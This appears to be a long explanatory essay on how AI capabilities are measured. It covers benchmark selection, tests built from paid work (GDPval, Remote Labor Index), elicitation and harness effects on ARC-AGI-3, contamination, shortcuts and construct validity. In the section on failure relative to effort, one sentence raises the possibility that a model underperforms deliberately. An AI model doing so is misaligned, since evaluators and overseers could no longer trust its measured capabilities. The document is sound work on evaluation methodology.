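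Raji and colleagues' main examples were ImageNet, which people had come to treat as a measure of general vision, and GLUE, a collection of English-language tasks treated as a measure of general language understanding. GLUE's creators had gathered 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then discarded many for practical reasons such as licensing and awkward file formats. In ImageNet, 45% of the pictures came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues thought that expanding such benchmarks would not help. They wanted benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks in a known context, and recommended studying broader abilities with other methods, such as building test items systematically and analysing errors.

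The problem is less the number of tasks in a benchmark than how they were chosen. A poll of 1,000 people can represent a country of millions because pollsters know who the voters are and can pick them at random. Nobody has a list of all the things people do with language, and GLUE's tasks are not a random sample of anything. The argument is therefore strong against anyone who presents a GLUE score as a sample of language use in general. It is weaker against a test based on a theory of the ability in question, because such a test doesn't have to sample everything. Raji and colleagues partly allow for this, saying they would have expected a real test of general ability to choose its tasks systematically or by reference to such a theory. They found that neither was true of these two benchmarks.

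Ehud Reiter argues in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters* that popular benchmarks neglect abilities that matter to users. He works on AI that supports patients, and has repeatedly seen language models write things that upset people. He was therefore pleased that GPT-4.5 seemed more emotionally sensitive, and frustrated when a journalist suggested that this mattered less because no standard benchmark measured it. Reiter had tried and failed to get support for building such a benchmark. He complains that the reasoning is circular, because people see an ability as unimportant when it has no benchmark, and then have little interest in creating one. The popular benchmarks test mathematics and hard science questions, which he says very few users ask about.

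Reiter wants more human evaluation and more measurement of effects in real use. A reader of his post gave the example of a study of clinicians who used an AI tool to write up their appointments. Reiter doubts that such evaluation will become common soon, and as a compromise he would accept benchmark suites that cover a much wider range of abilities, including the ones users care about. His objection is therefore to the choice of what to measure, and it would apply equally to a badly chosen set of tasks.

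### Two tests built from paid work

Since 2025, two groups have built large tests from work that people are paid to do. OpenAI's test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and estate agents. The researchers took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total earnings in each. They counted an occupation as digital if a language model classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work, and other experts reviewed the tasks.

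Experts in the same occupation compared the model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The headline figure is the share of comparisons in which the expert rated the model's work as good as or better than the professional's.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the other test, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built. They started with the 64 categories of work on the freelance platform Upwork and hired freelancers to provide past projects, each with the client's brief, the input files and the finished work. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's. The AI succeeds if most of them think that its work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's and that "a reasonable client" would accept it.

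| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 (220 public) | 240 (10 public) |
| Origin | Experts wrote them | Mostly past freelance jobs |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Designs, video, audio, 3D models |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Later score | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 15.8% (Fable 5, July 2026) |

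The 74% comes from Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, who count 60% wins and 14% ties. OpenAI has since given the test less prominence. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for its September 2026 model, omits GDPval from its table of results on professional work. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, was still running the tasks on new models that month. But as Brand and Burnham explain, its version has an AI judge compare models with one another. The comparison includes no human work, so it cannot show whether a model matches a professional.

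The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the newest Remote Labor Index figures, with Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, both behind Fable 5. The best score has risen sixfold since the index launched, but part of the increase is probably due to changed test conditions. According to Brand and Burnham, the first models had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised each draft until it approved it or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the others, because it costs more to run. The new scores are more useful because the conditions are closer to how a business would use these models, but the difference between the old and new scores doesn't show how much the models themselves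 improved.

Sampling error matters here too. Fable 5's score is 38 projects out of 240, with a standard error of about 2.4 points. Opus 4.8 completed 20 projects and GPT-5.5 completed 15, a gap too small to establish which is better. GDPval's public set has only five tasks per occupation. If a model succeeds about half the time, the standard error for a single occupation could be as large as 22 points, so the published win rates by occupation are very rough estimates. Having several experts judge each task makes the verdict on that task more reliable, but it doesn't reduce the error that comes from sampling only five tasks.

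The choice of weights can also change the order. At launch, Grok 4 completed five Remote Labor Index projects and GPT-5 completed four, so Grok 4 was ahead by the usual measure, which counts every project equally. But GPT-5's four projects were worth $1,180 and Grok 4's five were worth $858. (With so few successes, neither order means much.)

### What a win rate is worth

The main attraction of task performance is that someone can use it directly. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how much time an expert would save by asking a model to do a task, checking the result, and doing the task personally if it was not good enough. The expected time is

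M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's working time, R is the time to review its work, w is its win rate and H is the time the expert would need alone. On the public tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 took only about 4.5 minutes, which makes it 90 times faster than the expert. But its win rate was 39%, so the expected time was about 4.5 + 109 + 246 = 360 minutes, and the expert would work only 1.12 times as fast with the model as without it. With GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 12.5%, the expert would have been better off working alone.

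These figures could not have come from a score on a general reasoning test, because they depend on how long this particular work takes to do and check. They are still rough, since the calculation assumes that the expert must redo every losing effort from scratch, although other experts rated many of GPT-5's losing efforts as usable. The calculation also leaves out the cost of catastrophic failures. Experts judged about 3% of the losing efforts catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and one of those could cancel the savings from many successful tasks.

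### Mistakes by the judges

Two experts who judged the same GDPval comparison agreed only 71% of the time. When Patwardhan and colleagues showed other experts the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings favoured the model's version. Some of this disagreement reflects reasonable differences over style and layout. Any random error pulls win rates towards 50%, making a weak model look somewhat better than it is and a very strong one somewhat worse.

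Agreement on the Remote Labor Index was much higher, at 94.4%, but agreement is easy to achieve when almost all the work fails: two judges who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree 94% of the time. A separate exercise, in which judges compared two AI systems' work on the same project, provides better evidence that their judgments are reliable. They gave the same one of three answers 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance, and rarely preferred opposite systems. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on the main measure to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced judges and allowing more time than the average of 11 minutes spent on each project.

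Human judges are expensive, so both groups have tried to replace them. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, almost as often as the experts agreed with each other (71%). The Center for AI Safety tuned an AI judge to match human verdicts on older models, but it overrated the newer ones. It gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human judges, and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right software, a kind of task AI agents are still bad at.

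The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order even though its absolute scores were unreliable, a pattern also seen with ImageNet. But a client deciding whether to hire a freelancer needs a reliable absolute score.

### Work that is hard to test

Ecological validity is the degree to which test conditions resemble the conditions of real use. Tests built from paid work have more of it than exams do, but their designers had to leave out a lot of real work to make the tests gradable. The Remote Labor Index excludes physical work, work whose results take time to appear (such as improving a website's search ranking), and work that evaluators cannot easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. It also excludes tutoring, because the tutor has to interact with the client, and project management, because it takes a team. Only 43 of the 64 Upwork categories were eligible,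 and the final projects cover 23. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an AI could score 100% and still do worse than people at the excluded work.

GDPval excludes tasks that need personal data, proprietary software, a lot of unwritten knowledge or communication with other people. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) had a language model simulate workers in hundreds of occupations and estimate, step by step, how much time a chatbot would save them. Apart from limits inherent to chatbots, such as having no body, the main obstacles to saving time were privacy rules and proprietary systems. Simulated workers are weak evidence about real ones, but if the result is right, GDPval leaves out some of the main things that stop models from being useful.

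The remaining tasks are also specified more fully than real ones. A GDPval prompt contains everything the model needs to know, whereas an employee often has to work out what the boss wants and where the relevant file is. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of this by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Remote Labor Index projects also come with all the necessary information, but Brand and Burnham think this is more realistic for freelance work, which involves much less background. They add that neither test allows discussion with the client once work has begun.

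A test's conditions can change while its tasks stay the same. More than half of GDPval's tasks involve research on the web, and Brand and Burnham found that about 5% are written as if from a date that has now passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model that attempts it in 2026 can look up what happened.

Patwardhan and colleagues reply that other measures of economic impact, such as adoption rates, only show results years later, while a test can give some warning. They describe GDPval as a first version and plan to make later ones more interactive. Brand and Burnham also defend these tests. They expect higher-scoring models to be more useful in practice, but as assistants that people give separate tasks. Even a perfect score would not mean that a model could take over a whole job, because somebody would still have to plan the work, hand it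 out and check it.

Tests can be much more realistic than this. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) mentions Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates. It has suppliers, customers and bills, and nobody has simplified the task. But it is one café, so its success or failure would be poor evidence of how well AI would run another. Epoch AI expects more tests of this kind, perhaps as repeated case studies. The clinic faces the same trade-off between realism and sample size on a smaller scale, since it could run the model on live letters for a week or on a large sample from the archive.

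### Who the model is compared with

GDPval compares models with unusually accomplished professionals, though reports often describe a 50% win rate as equal to human performance. OpenAI required at least four years' experience and a record of promotion and recognition, and many of its experts had worked at places like Goldman Sachs, Google or the US Department of Justice. A model that loses to these experts 60% of the time may still do better than the average person in the occupation. However, the experts were writing tasks for a research project, and perhaps took less care than they would have for a client.

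The Remote Labor Index avoids the second problem because most of its human work was done for real clients. However, the standard is the freelancer's own work, so the freelancer scores 100% by definition. Another freelancer given the same briefs would surely do worse on some projects, and would fail those under the same rule. The evaluators would need to test a second set of freelancers to say how far 15.8% is from human performance. The selection of projects may also have raised the standard, because freelancers chose which past work to offer and the researchers added 33 projects by searching for high-quality examples online.

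### From one set of tasks to the next

GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval and completed 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compare the model with a professional on valuable digital work, yet the first result would have been a poor predictor of the second. The kind of work seems to matter more than the amount. Although the Remote Labor Index has longer projects, the Center for AI Safety found that success there does not fall as the time a human needs rises, which is why it does not report a time horizon (the length of task a model can complete). Models can produce some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

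Mazeika and colleagues nevertheless argue that an AI able to do all current remote work, without having merely adapted to the test, would probably have general cognitive skills like a person's and could learn new jobs as they appeared. This may well be true, but it is a claim about capability, and a task score alone is not enough to support it. The claim is also about a system that can do all of that work, so a score of 15.8% gives little idea of which new jobs a model could do.

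Wan and colleagues tested a more limited kind of generalisation, within a single occupation. They were concerned that existing benchmarks concentrate on the wrong work. By one estimate they cite, mathematics and coding take up 39.7% of benchmarking effort but account for 3.5% of US jobs. *ORQA* (2026) raises the same concern, noting that a high score on an abstract test does not mean a model could help a mechanic or a nurse. Wan and colleagues had a language model write 50 realistic requests for each of 43 GDPval occupations, and had a second model judge the answers of ten models. They then checked whether the ten models ranked in the same order on, for example, the accounting requests as on GDPval's accounting tasks.

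The new tests' rankings matched GDPval's to a fair extent, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. In most comparisons, the new tests predicted GDPval scores at least as well as generic capability benchmarks did, and seven of nine results were statistically significant. Wan and colleagues estimate that their questions cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's.

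With only ten models, however, a correlation of 0.67 for a single occupation is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. It is also unclear how much of the tests' predictive success comes from matching the occupation. In related tests that Wan and colleagues built for particular work activities, the models ranked in much the same order whatever the activity. A test for accountants might therefore predict GDPval's accounting results simply by identifying the better models overall. Zhu's finding that economic benchmarks do not form a statistically separate group also supports this explanation.

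Even if a test ranks models in the same order as real work would, it doesn't show how well they would do that work. A law firm could use such a test to decide which model to try first, but it would have to test that model on a sample of its own work to find out how often the contracts are good enough to send to a client.

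## Why a test result can misrepresent a capability

If an evaluator tells the clinic's model to answer with four-digit department codes, the model may misroute letters it understood because it mixes up the codes. Its score would then be too low as a measure of reading comprehension. The score would be too high if the model routed letters correctly using only the department name printed at the top of each one, since it could do that without understanding the rest of the letter. Both scores could still accurately measure how well the model does the clinic's work, as long as the clinic really uses those codes and receives letters with the right department's name printed on them.

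### Failure despite competence

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" but knows how to conjugate "swim". People also lose track of sentences with several nested clauses because they run out of working memory. By contrast, someone who speaks only English and can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks knowledge of the language.

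Psychologists distinguish performance from capability when they study babies and animals, which cannot explain themselves. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But when researchers showed them objects resting on a surface and objects floating in the air, the babies looked longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. They may drop toys because they have poor control of their hands. A more accommodating test can also confirm that a capability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that might only mean that they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar.

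Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines need the same care, and drew three proposals from research on image recognition:

- **Give the machine human limits.** Tiny changes to a photograph, invisible to people, can make a program mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers made the programs view pictures through a model of the human retina, the changes needed to fool them also made the cat look like a dog to people who saw it briefly.
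- **Give people the machine's limits.** Programs have labelled patterns of visual noise as crossword puzzles or bagels, but they had to pick from a fixed list of labels. People who had to pick from such a list agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.
- **Fit the task to each.** In one study, people's accuracy collapsed when a small patch of a picture shrank past a certain size, while programs' accuracy fell gradually. The researchers had selected the patches to suit people. When another team selected patches to suit the programs, their accuracy collapsed too.

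Firestone also describes a failure that is harder to attribute to the test. Nine image-recognition networks could learn to tell whether one shape was inside another, but they stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network learned almost nothing from a million. Poor visual acuity cannot explain this, and neither can the answer format, since people and networks chose between the same two answers. Another test might still reveal the ability, but Firestone thinks so few other explanations remain that we can be more confident these networks lack it.

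### How the way of asking hides what a model knows

Young children often fail a test because of something incidental, such as not understanding the question. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) tests whether such demands also affect weaker language models more than stronger ones. The study used 13 open models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models are old by current standards and were trained only to predict text.

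Researchers can measure the probability that a language model assigns to any continuation of a text without asking it anything. Hu and Frank tested each of four abilities in a less demanding and a more demanding way.

| Ability | Less demanding | More demanding |
|---|---|---|
| Completing patterns in grids of digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | Write the answer |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and tempting answers | Write the answer |
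| Predicting the last word of a passage | Read off the word's probability | Read off its probability after a question asking for the next word |
| Telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences | Compare the two sentences' probabilities | Ask which sentence is more grammatical |

For three of the four abilities, they measured the effect of the extra demands as a difference in log odds:

gap = ln(a/(1 − a)) − ln(b/(1 − b))

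where a is accuracy by the less demanding method and b is accuracy by the more demanding one. A model that scored 70% one way and 50% the other would have a gap of about 0.85. For word prediction, they subtracted one log probability from the other.

The less demanding method generally gave better results, and the gap tended to shrink as models got larger. The shrinkage was statistically significant for digit patterns (p = 0.009), grammar (p = 0.046) and word prediction (p = 0.005), but not for the tempting answers. (A p-value indicates how surprising such a pattern would be if model size made no difference, not how large the effect is.) The gap hardly changed with size in the Pythia family of models on several tests. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten stages of its training on digit patterns and word prediction, and the less demanding method showed good performance earlier on both.

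Guessing may account for some of the gap. With the tempting answers, the less demanding method counts a model as right if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than the tempting one, so a model with no relevant ability would be right about half the time. If it had to write an answer, it would almost never be right. This would produce a large gap even without any hidden ability. Hu and Frank report that small models gave the correct answer a slightly higher probability than the tempting one, but gave other answers a much higher probability than both. The grammar results are more convincing, because guessing gives 50% by either method.

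Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, object to the grammar results for another reason. They call it a double standard to judge people on whether they can tell if a single sentence is grammatical, but models only on how they rank two sentences. They took the probabilities from all 13 models and looked for the cut-off that best separated grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Even the best cut-offs classified only 55% to 61% of sentences correctly.

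The low figures are partly expected, because length and rare words also make a sentence less probable. A model with flawless grammar could assign a lower probability to a long, correct sentence than to a short, incorrect one. Comparing two nearly identical sentences largely removes this problem. Leivada and colleagues reply that needing such a comparison is itself a difference from people, and that models may rate grammatical sentences as more probable only because they are more common in the training data. Hu and Frank's experiment is good evidence that direct questions failed to reveal some of what the models had learned about grammatical sentences, but it doesn't establish that the models have the same kind of grammatical knowledge as people.

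### Failure relative to effort

Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's best performance by changing the prompt, supplying tools, allowing more attempts or training the model further. A model that fails after little elicitation may still have the capability. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, call neglecting this possibility "auxiliary oversight". They argue that researchers readily attribute a person's failure to nerves or distraction, but usually treat a language model's failure as evidence that it lacks the capability.

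Millière and Rathkopf describe two causes of misleading failures besides incidental demands of the kind Hu and Frank studied. One is too little computation. They tested an experimental model that can repeat an internal step many times before answering. It had to complete a sentence about someone who tried to put glow sticks in jars, "but had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". The model favoured "jars" with few repetitions and "glow sticks" with more. The other cause is interference inside the model. Researchers trained small networks on a kind of addition that wraps round like the hours on a clock. The networks developed a general method, but answers they had memorised earlier kept disrupting it until further training removed those answers.

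ARC-AGI-3 is a recent example of how much elicitation can matter. It is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions the system takes on each level with the number people took on their first try. A system gets 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the human baseline. A program called a harness passes the game to the model, carries out its moves and controls what the model can remember.

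The official harness for the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. Its overall score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026).

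In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues got 95.35% on the public games from a model that had scored 38.3% on them. An evaluator who saw only the lower score could reasonably have concluded that it was close to the model's limit. Their harness, Schema, has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. They also used more reasoning to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which raised the overall score somewhat.

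The 13.3% result accurately measured GPT-5.6 Sol's performance in the official harness but was a very poor guide to what the model could do in others. A failure therefore shows only that a model did not succeed with the effort evaluators made, and it is hard to interpret unless they report which prompts, tools and training they tried and how many attempts they allowed. A model might also underperform deliberately.

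### Success without the competence

Contamination, where the training data contains test items or close copies of them, gives a model the advantage of a student who has seen the exam paper. In an earlier version of their article, Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model with a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, because it could not answer a sum missing from the table.

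Contamination is often difficult to confirm or rule out. GPT-4 did better than older models on grammar questions that Leivada and colleagues had written. It may have been a better model, or it may have been trained on the questions, which, as they point out, were online by then and had been discussed on social media. Some of Hu and Frank's material was also public before the models' training ended. They weren't very worried, because they were interested in the difference between two methods, not the scores themselves, and saw no strong reason to expect contamination to favour either method. This is reasonable for most of their tests but less so for word prediction. A model that had memorised a passage might recall its last word more easily when the passage appeared as it did in training than when a question came before it.

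A model can also succeed on items it has never seen by using a shortcut, a rule that works on the test but has little to do with the capability. The department names on the clinic's letters allow one such shortcut. Firestone describes another, in which image-recognition networks relied on texture. When researchers gave a picture of a cat the skin of an elephant, many networks called it an elephant. Ordinary photographs cannot reveal this reliance because the cats in them have both the shape and the texture of cats. Researchers then trained networks on pictures in which texture was no help, and the networks learned to use shape. They could have learned this earlier, but their previous training had not required it.

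Developers can also design a system for a particular test without giving it the answers. A short program designed this way scored 96 on IQ tests, and its score would be weak evidence of intelligence even if every item were new.

### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that skill at any task cannot measure intelligence, because developers can raise it as much as they like. They can give the system so much practice that almost every test situation resembles one it has met, or build in the knowledge themselves. The skill may then reflect the developers' resources more than the system's ability to handle something new.

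Chollet therefore proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Without its weights and averages, his formula has the form

generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

where generalisation difficulty is roughly how much the test demands beyond what the system could have picked up in training. If two systems reach the same skill at the same task, the one that started with less knowledge and needed less practice is more intelligent. He defined these quantities by the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, which nobody can calculate in general, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for scoring them.

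Chollet designed a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, in which each puzzle gives a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another. The system has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, which makes practice less useful. The puzzles draw only on knowledge that Chollet thought all people acquire very early, such as that objects persist and can be counted. The ARC Prize foundation has since released two harder versions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

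AI scores have risen very quickly on both newer tests, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the yearly ARC-AGI-2 competition, which uses hidden puzzles, rose from 24.03% to 91.25%. The best score ARC Prize had verified on the unpublished games of ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51% at launch in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning. On 96% of levels, it used fewer actions than the median person tested. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100% with the second kind of harness.

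The ARC-AGI-3 score counts actions, so it measures how quickly a system learns an unfamiliar game. But it doesn't account for what the system knew before the first move, which Chollet's formula includes in the denominator. A language model has already learned from an enormous quantity of text, and its developers may have trained it on similar games. A high score therefore shows that the system can now learn new games efficiently, but not how much training it needed to be able to do so.

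Competitors can also supply some of the skill themselves. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the competitions' public leaderboards. It runs on modest hardware with no internet access. On ARC-AGI-3, its agents test guesses about the rules with short bursts of moves, and keep files of what they have confirmed and ruled out. One submission for each test also used a model with extra training by trial and error. Frieder credits the results to many such choices rather than to any single component. By Chollet's argument, part of this score reflects skill that the developers supplied. But nobody trained the system on the test games, so the score is still much better evidence of an ability to learn than a high score on a familiar exam would be.

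### Correcting one error can cause the other

An evaluator who suspects memorisation or a shortcut can change the test in ways that should not affect a system with the capability, then check whether the system still succeeds. Results for GPT-5.6 Sol allow a simple version of this check. Zeng and colleagues note that, with the official harness, it scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-3's public games and 7.78% on the unpublished ones. Familiarity with the public games could explain the difference, but the unpublished games could also be harder for models, which the scoring would not correct for because it adjusts only for how many actions people need.

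In 2026, ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra on the same unpublished games with two harnesses. The standard one lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" preserves its reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
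| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

The model's success depended heavily on the harness. More reasoning helped a great deal with the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter, perhaps because the model was using the extra reasoning to reconstruct what it had lost under the standard harness.

The harness can't fully explain Astra's 99.9%, although Constantin (2026) attributes the score to it in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The adapter makes the same two kinds of change that OpenAI made for GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached only 38.3% with them on the public games. Most of the difference between the two results must therefore come from the models.

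Whether a harness reveals a capability or supplies it depends on what the test is supposed to measure. ARC Prize lists exploring, building a model of the game, setting goals and planning as the abilities its test should measure. The adapter gives the model back its own earlier thoughts, which doesn't do any of those things for it. Schema tells the model to write the rules as a program and test them against the evidence, which is a large part of building a model of a game. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the adapter is therefore better evidence of its own capability than GPT-5.6 Sol's 95.35% with Schema, which Sol reached only after people had told it how to investigate. If an evaluator keeps adding help until a system succeeds, the score may reflect the help rather than the system's own capability.

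Attempts to expose false successes can also go wrong. In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu found that language models matched or beat the average person on several kinds of analogy. In one kind, ABC becomes ABE and the model has to change MNO in the same way. The answer is MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, Lewis and Mitchell then tried the puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. If the alphabet began J, D, W, R, the letter two places after D would be R. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

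Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models did badly without tools. The new test may therefore have stopped models from relying on the familiar alphabet but introduced another problem. Counting takes so little effort for a person looking at the list that the test's designers could easily have missed this problem.

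People who suspect false success may also dismiss a real competence because it works in an unfamiliar way. Millière and Rathkopf call this "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model's method must lack generality if it differs substantially from the human one. They cite linguists who hold that language models have no real grasp of syntax because they are statistical systems trained to predict words. Studies of the models' internals suggest that they do represent the nested structure of sentences, though perhaps not as linguists' theories describe it.

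Millière and Rathkopf judge a model by whether its method is robust and general. By that standard, models that add by guessing at carries from left to right fall short because the heuristic fails with four numbers. Not starting on the right, as people do, wouldn't by itself count against them. Millière and Rathkopf accept human abilities as a place to start looking, but not as a list of requirements. This is their answer to the objection that human minds are the only sensible yardstick because they are the only undisputed examples of thinking with language.

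### When a hidden competence cannot be disproved

If people can blame an unspecified side factor, they can explain away any failure by a model. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to meet a standard under fair testing conditions, and fair conditions as those in which nothing incidental impedes the mechanisms behind the competence. By themselves, these definitions let someone respond to every failure by saying that the conditions must have been unfair, so no one would ever have to accept that a competence was missing.

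The excuse is testable only if it predicts something besides the failure it explains. In the alphabet dispute, the defender blames counting. If that is right, a model with a reliable counting tool should solve the shuffled puzzles, and without the tool it should do worst on the ones that require the most counting. If it still fails with the tool, the defender should give up the excuse or find separate evidence for a new one. Evaluators can also give the tool to a weaker model that fails the ordinary puzzles. If that model then solves the shuffled ones, the tool is probably doing more than counting.

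This kind of test requires agreement on what is incidental. Hu and Frank use arithmetic to distinguish incidental demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, whereas presenting the sums as stories adds a demand unrelated to arithmetic. Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as real if it lowers performance, and as incidental if it is conceptually separate from the capability. This works well for separating grammar from answering questions about grammar. It is less clear for reasoning by analogy, since someone could argue that keeping track of positions in a new sequence is part of seeing how two sequences correspond. No experiment will settle that argument, so evaluators need to decide what the capability includes before they see the results.

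Millière and Rathkopf recommend also looking inside the model for evidence, because two models can fail in the same way for different reasons. One may have no mechanism for the task, while the other has one that something else suppresses. They consider the objection that a competence so easily suppressed is merely fragile. They reply that if researchers can isolate a general mechanism and show that it works, then it exists, even if it doesn't always determine the model's answer. This is convincing for the small networks that learned clock addition, where researchers could identify the general method and the memorised answers separately. But having the general method doesn't make a network any more reliable for someone who uses it before the memorised answers stop interfering.

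Internal evidence can also mislead. Millière and Rathkopf warn that what looks like the right feature or circuit in a network can contribute little to what the network does. Researchers therefore also need to show that disabling or altering it changes the answers. Outsiders usually cannot do this with the leading commercial models. Even Hu and Frank's simpler method, which needs the probabilities behind each answer, was impossible with them. Leivada and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI had stopped providing these probabilities for most of its models.

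## Checking whether a benchmark measures the capability it names

Without evidence from inside a model, evaluators have to judge from its answers whether a test measured what they wanted. Developers often skip this step. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it cited a score of 87% on questions from GPQA as evidence of graduate-level reasoning, and other developers use the benchmark the same way. GPQA's 448 science questions were written to study how people can supervise AI systems when answers are hard to check.

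Reuel, in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, compares three claims that people might base on a model's GPQA score: that the model has graduate-level reasoning, that it can write someone's research paper, and that it can help with high-school homework. The homework claim may need little more than a check that models with higher scores give better help. The reasoning claim is harder to support, because it requires breaking reasoning down into parts that a test can measure and defending that breakdown. Reuel doubts that GPQA supports it, since the questions cover only three subjects, are all multiple choice and do not necessarily require reasoning.

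Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. To justify saying that a benchmark measures reasoning, an evaluator has to define reasoning, show that the items cover it, rule out other explanations of the scores, and show that the scores relate to other results as the definition predicts.

### Leaving something out and letting something in

A test has construct underrepresentation when it leaves out part of the capability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The questions therefore use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a benchmark that reuses them would not predict how well models handle larger numbers.

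The opposite fault is construct irrelevance, where scores depend on something outside the construct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, mention a test of reasoning about data whose scores also depended strongly on a tendency to answer "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the question. Format requirements can have a similar effect in language model benchmarks. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require structured output such as JSON, and a model can solve the problem but format its answer incorrectly.

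It isn't always obvious which skills are irrelevant to the capability a benchmark names. GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, was presented as a way to probe informal reasoning. Its designers attributed its difficulty to the combination of reading comprehension and logical reasoning. The problems also require arithmetic, so they gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would prefer to let every model answer with an expression such as 3 × 14 + 5 and have the scoring program calculate the result. They would also rate how much reading and how much reasoning each problem demands. They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics problems, although contamination has probably raised the scores. They are less sure what it shows about logical reasoning in general.

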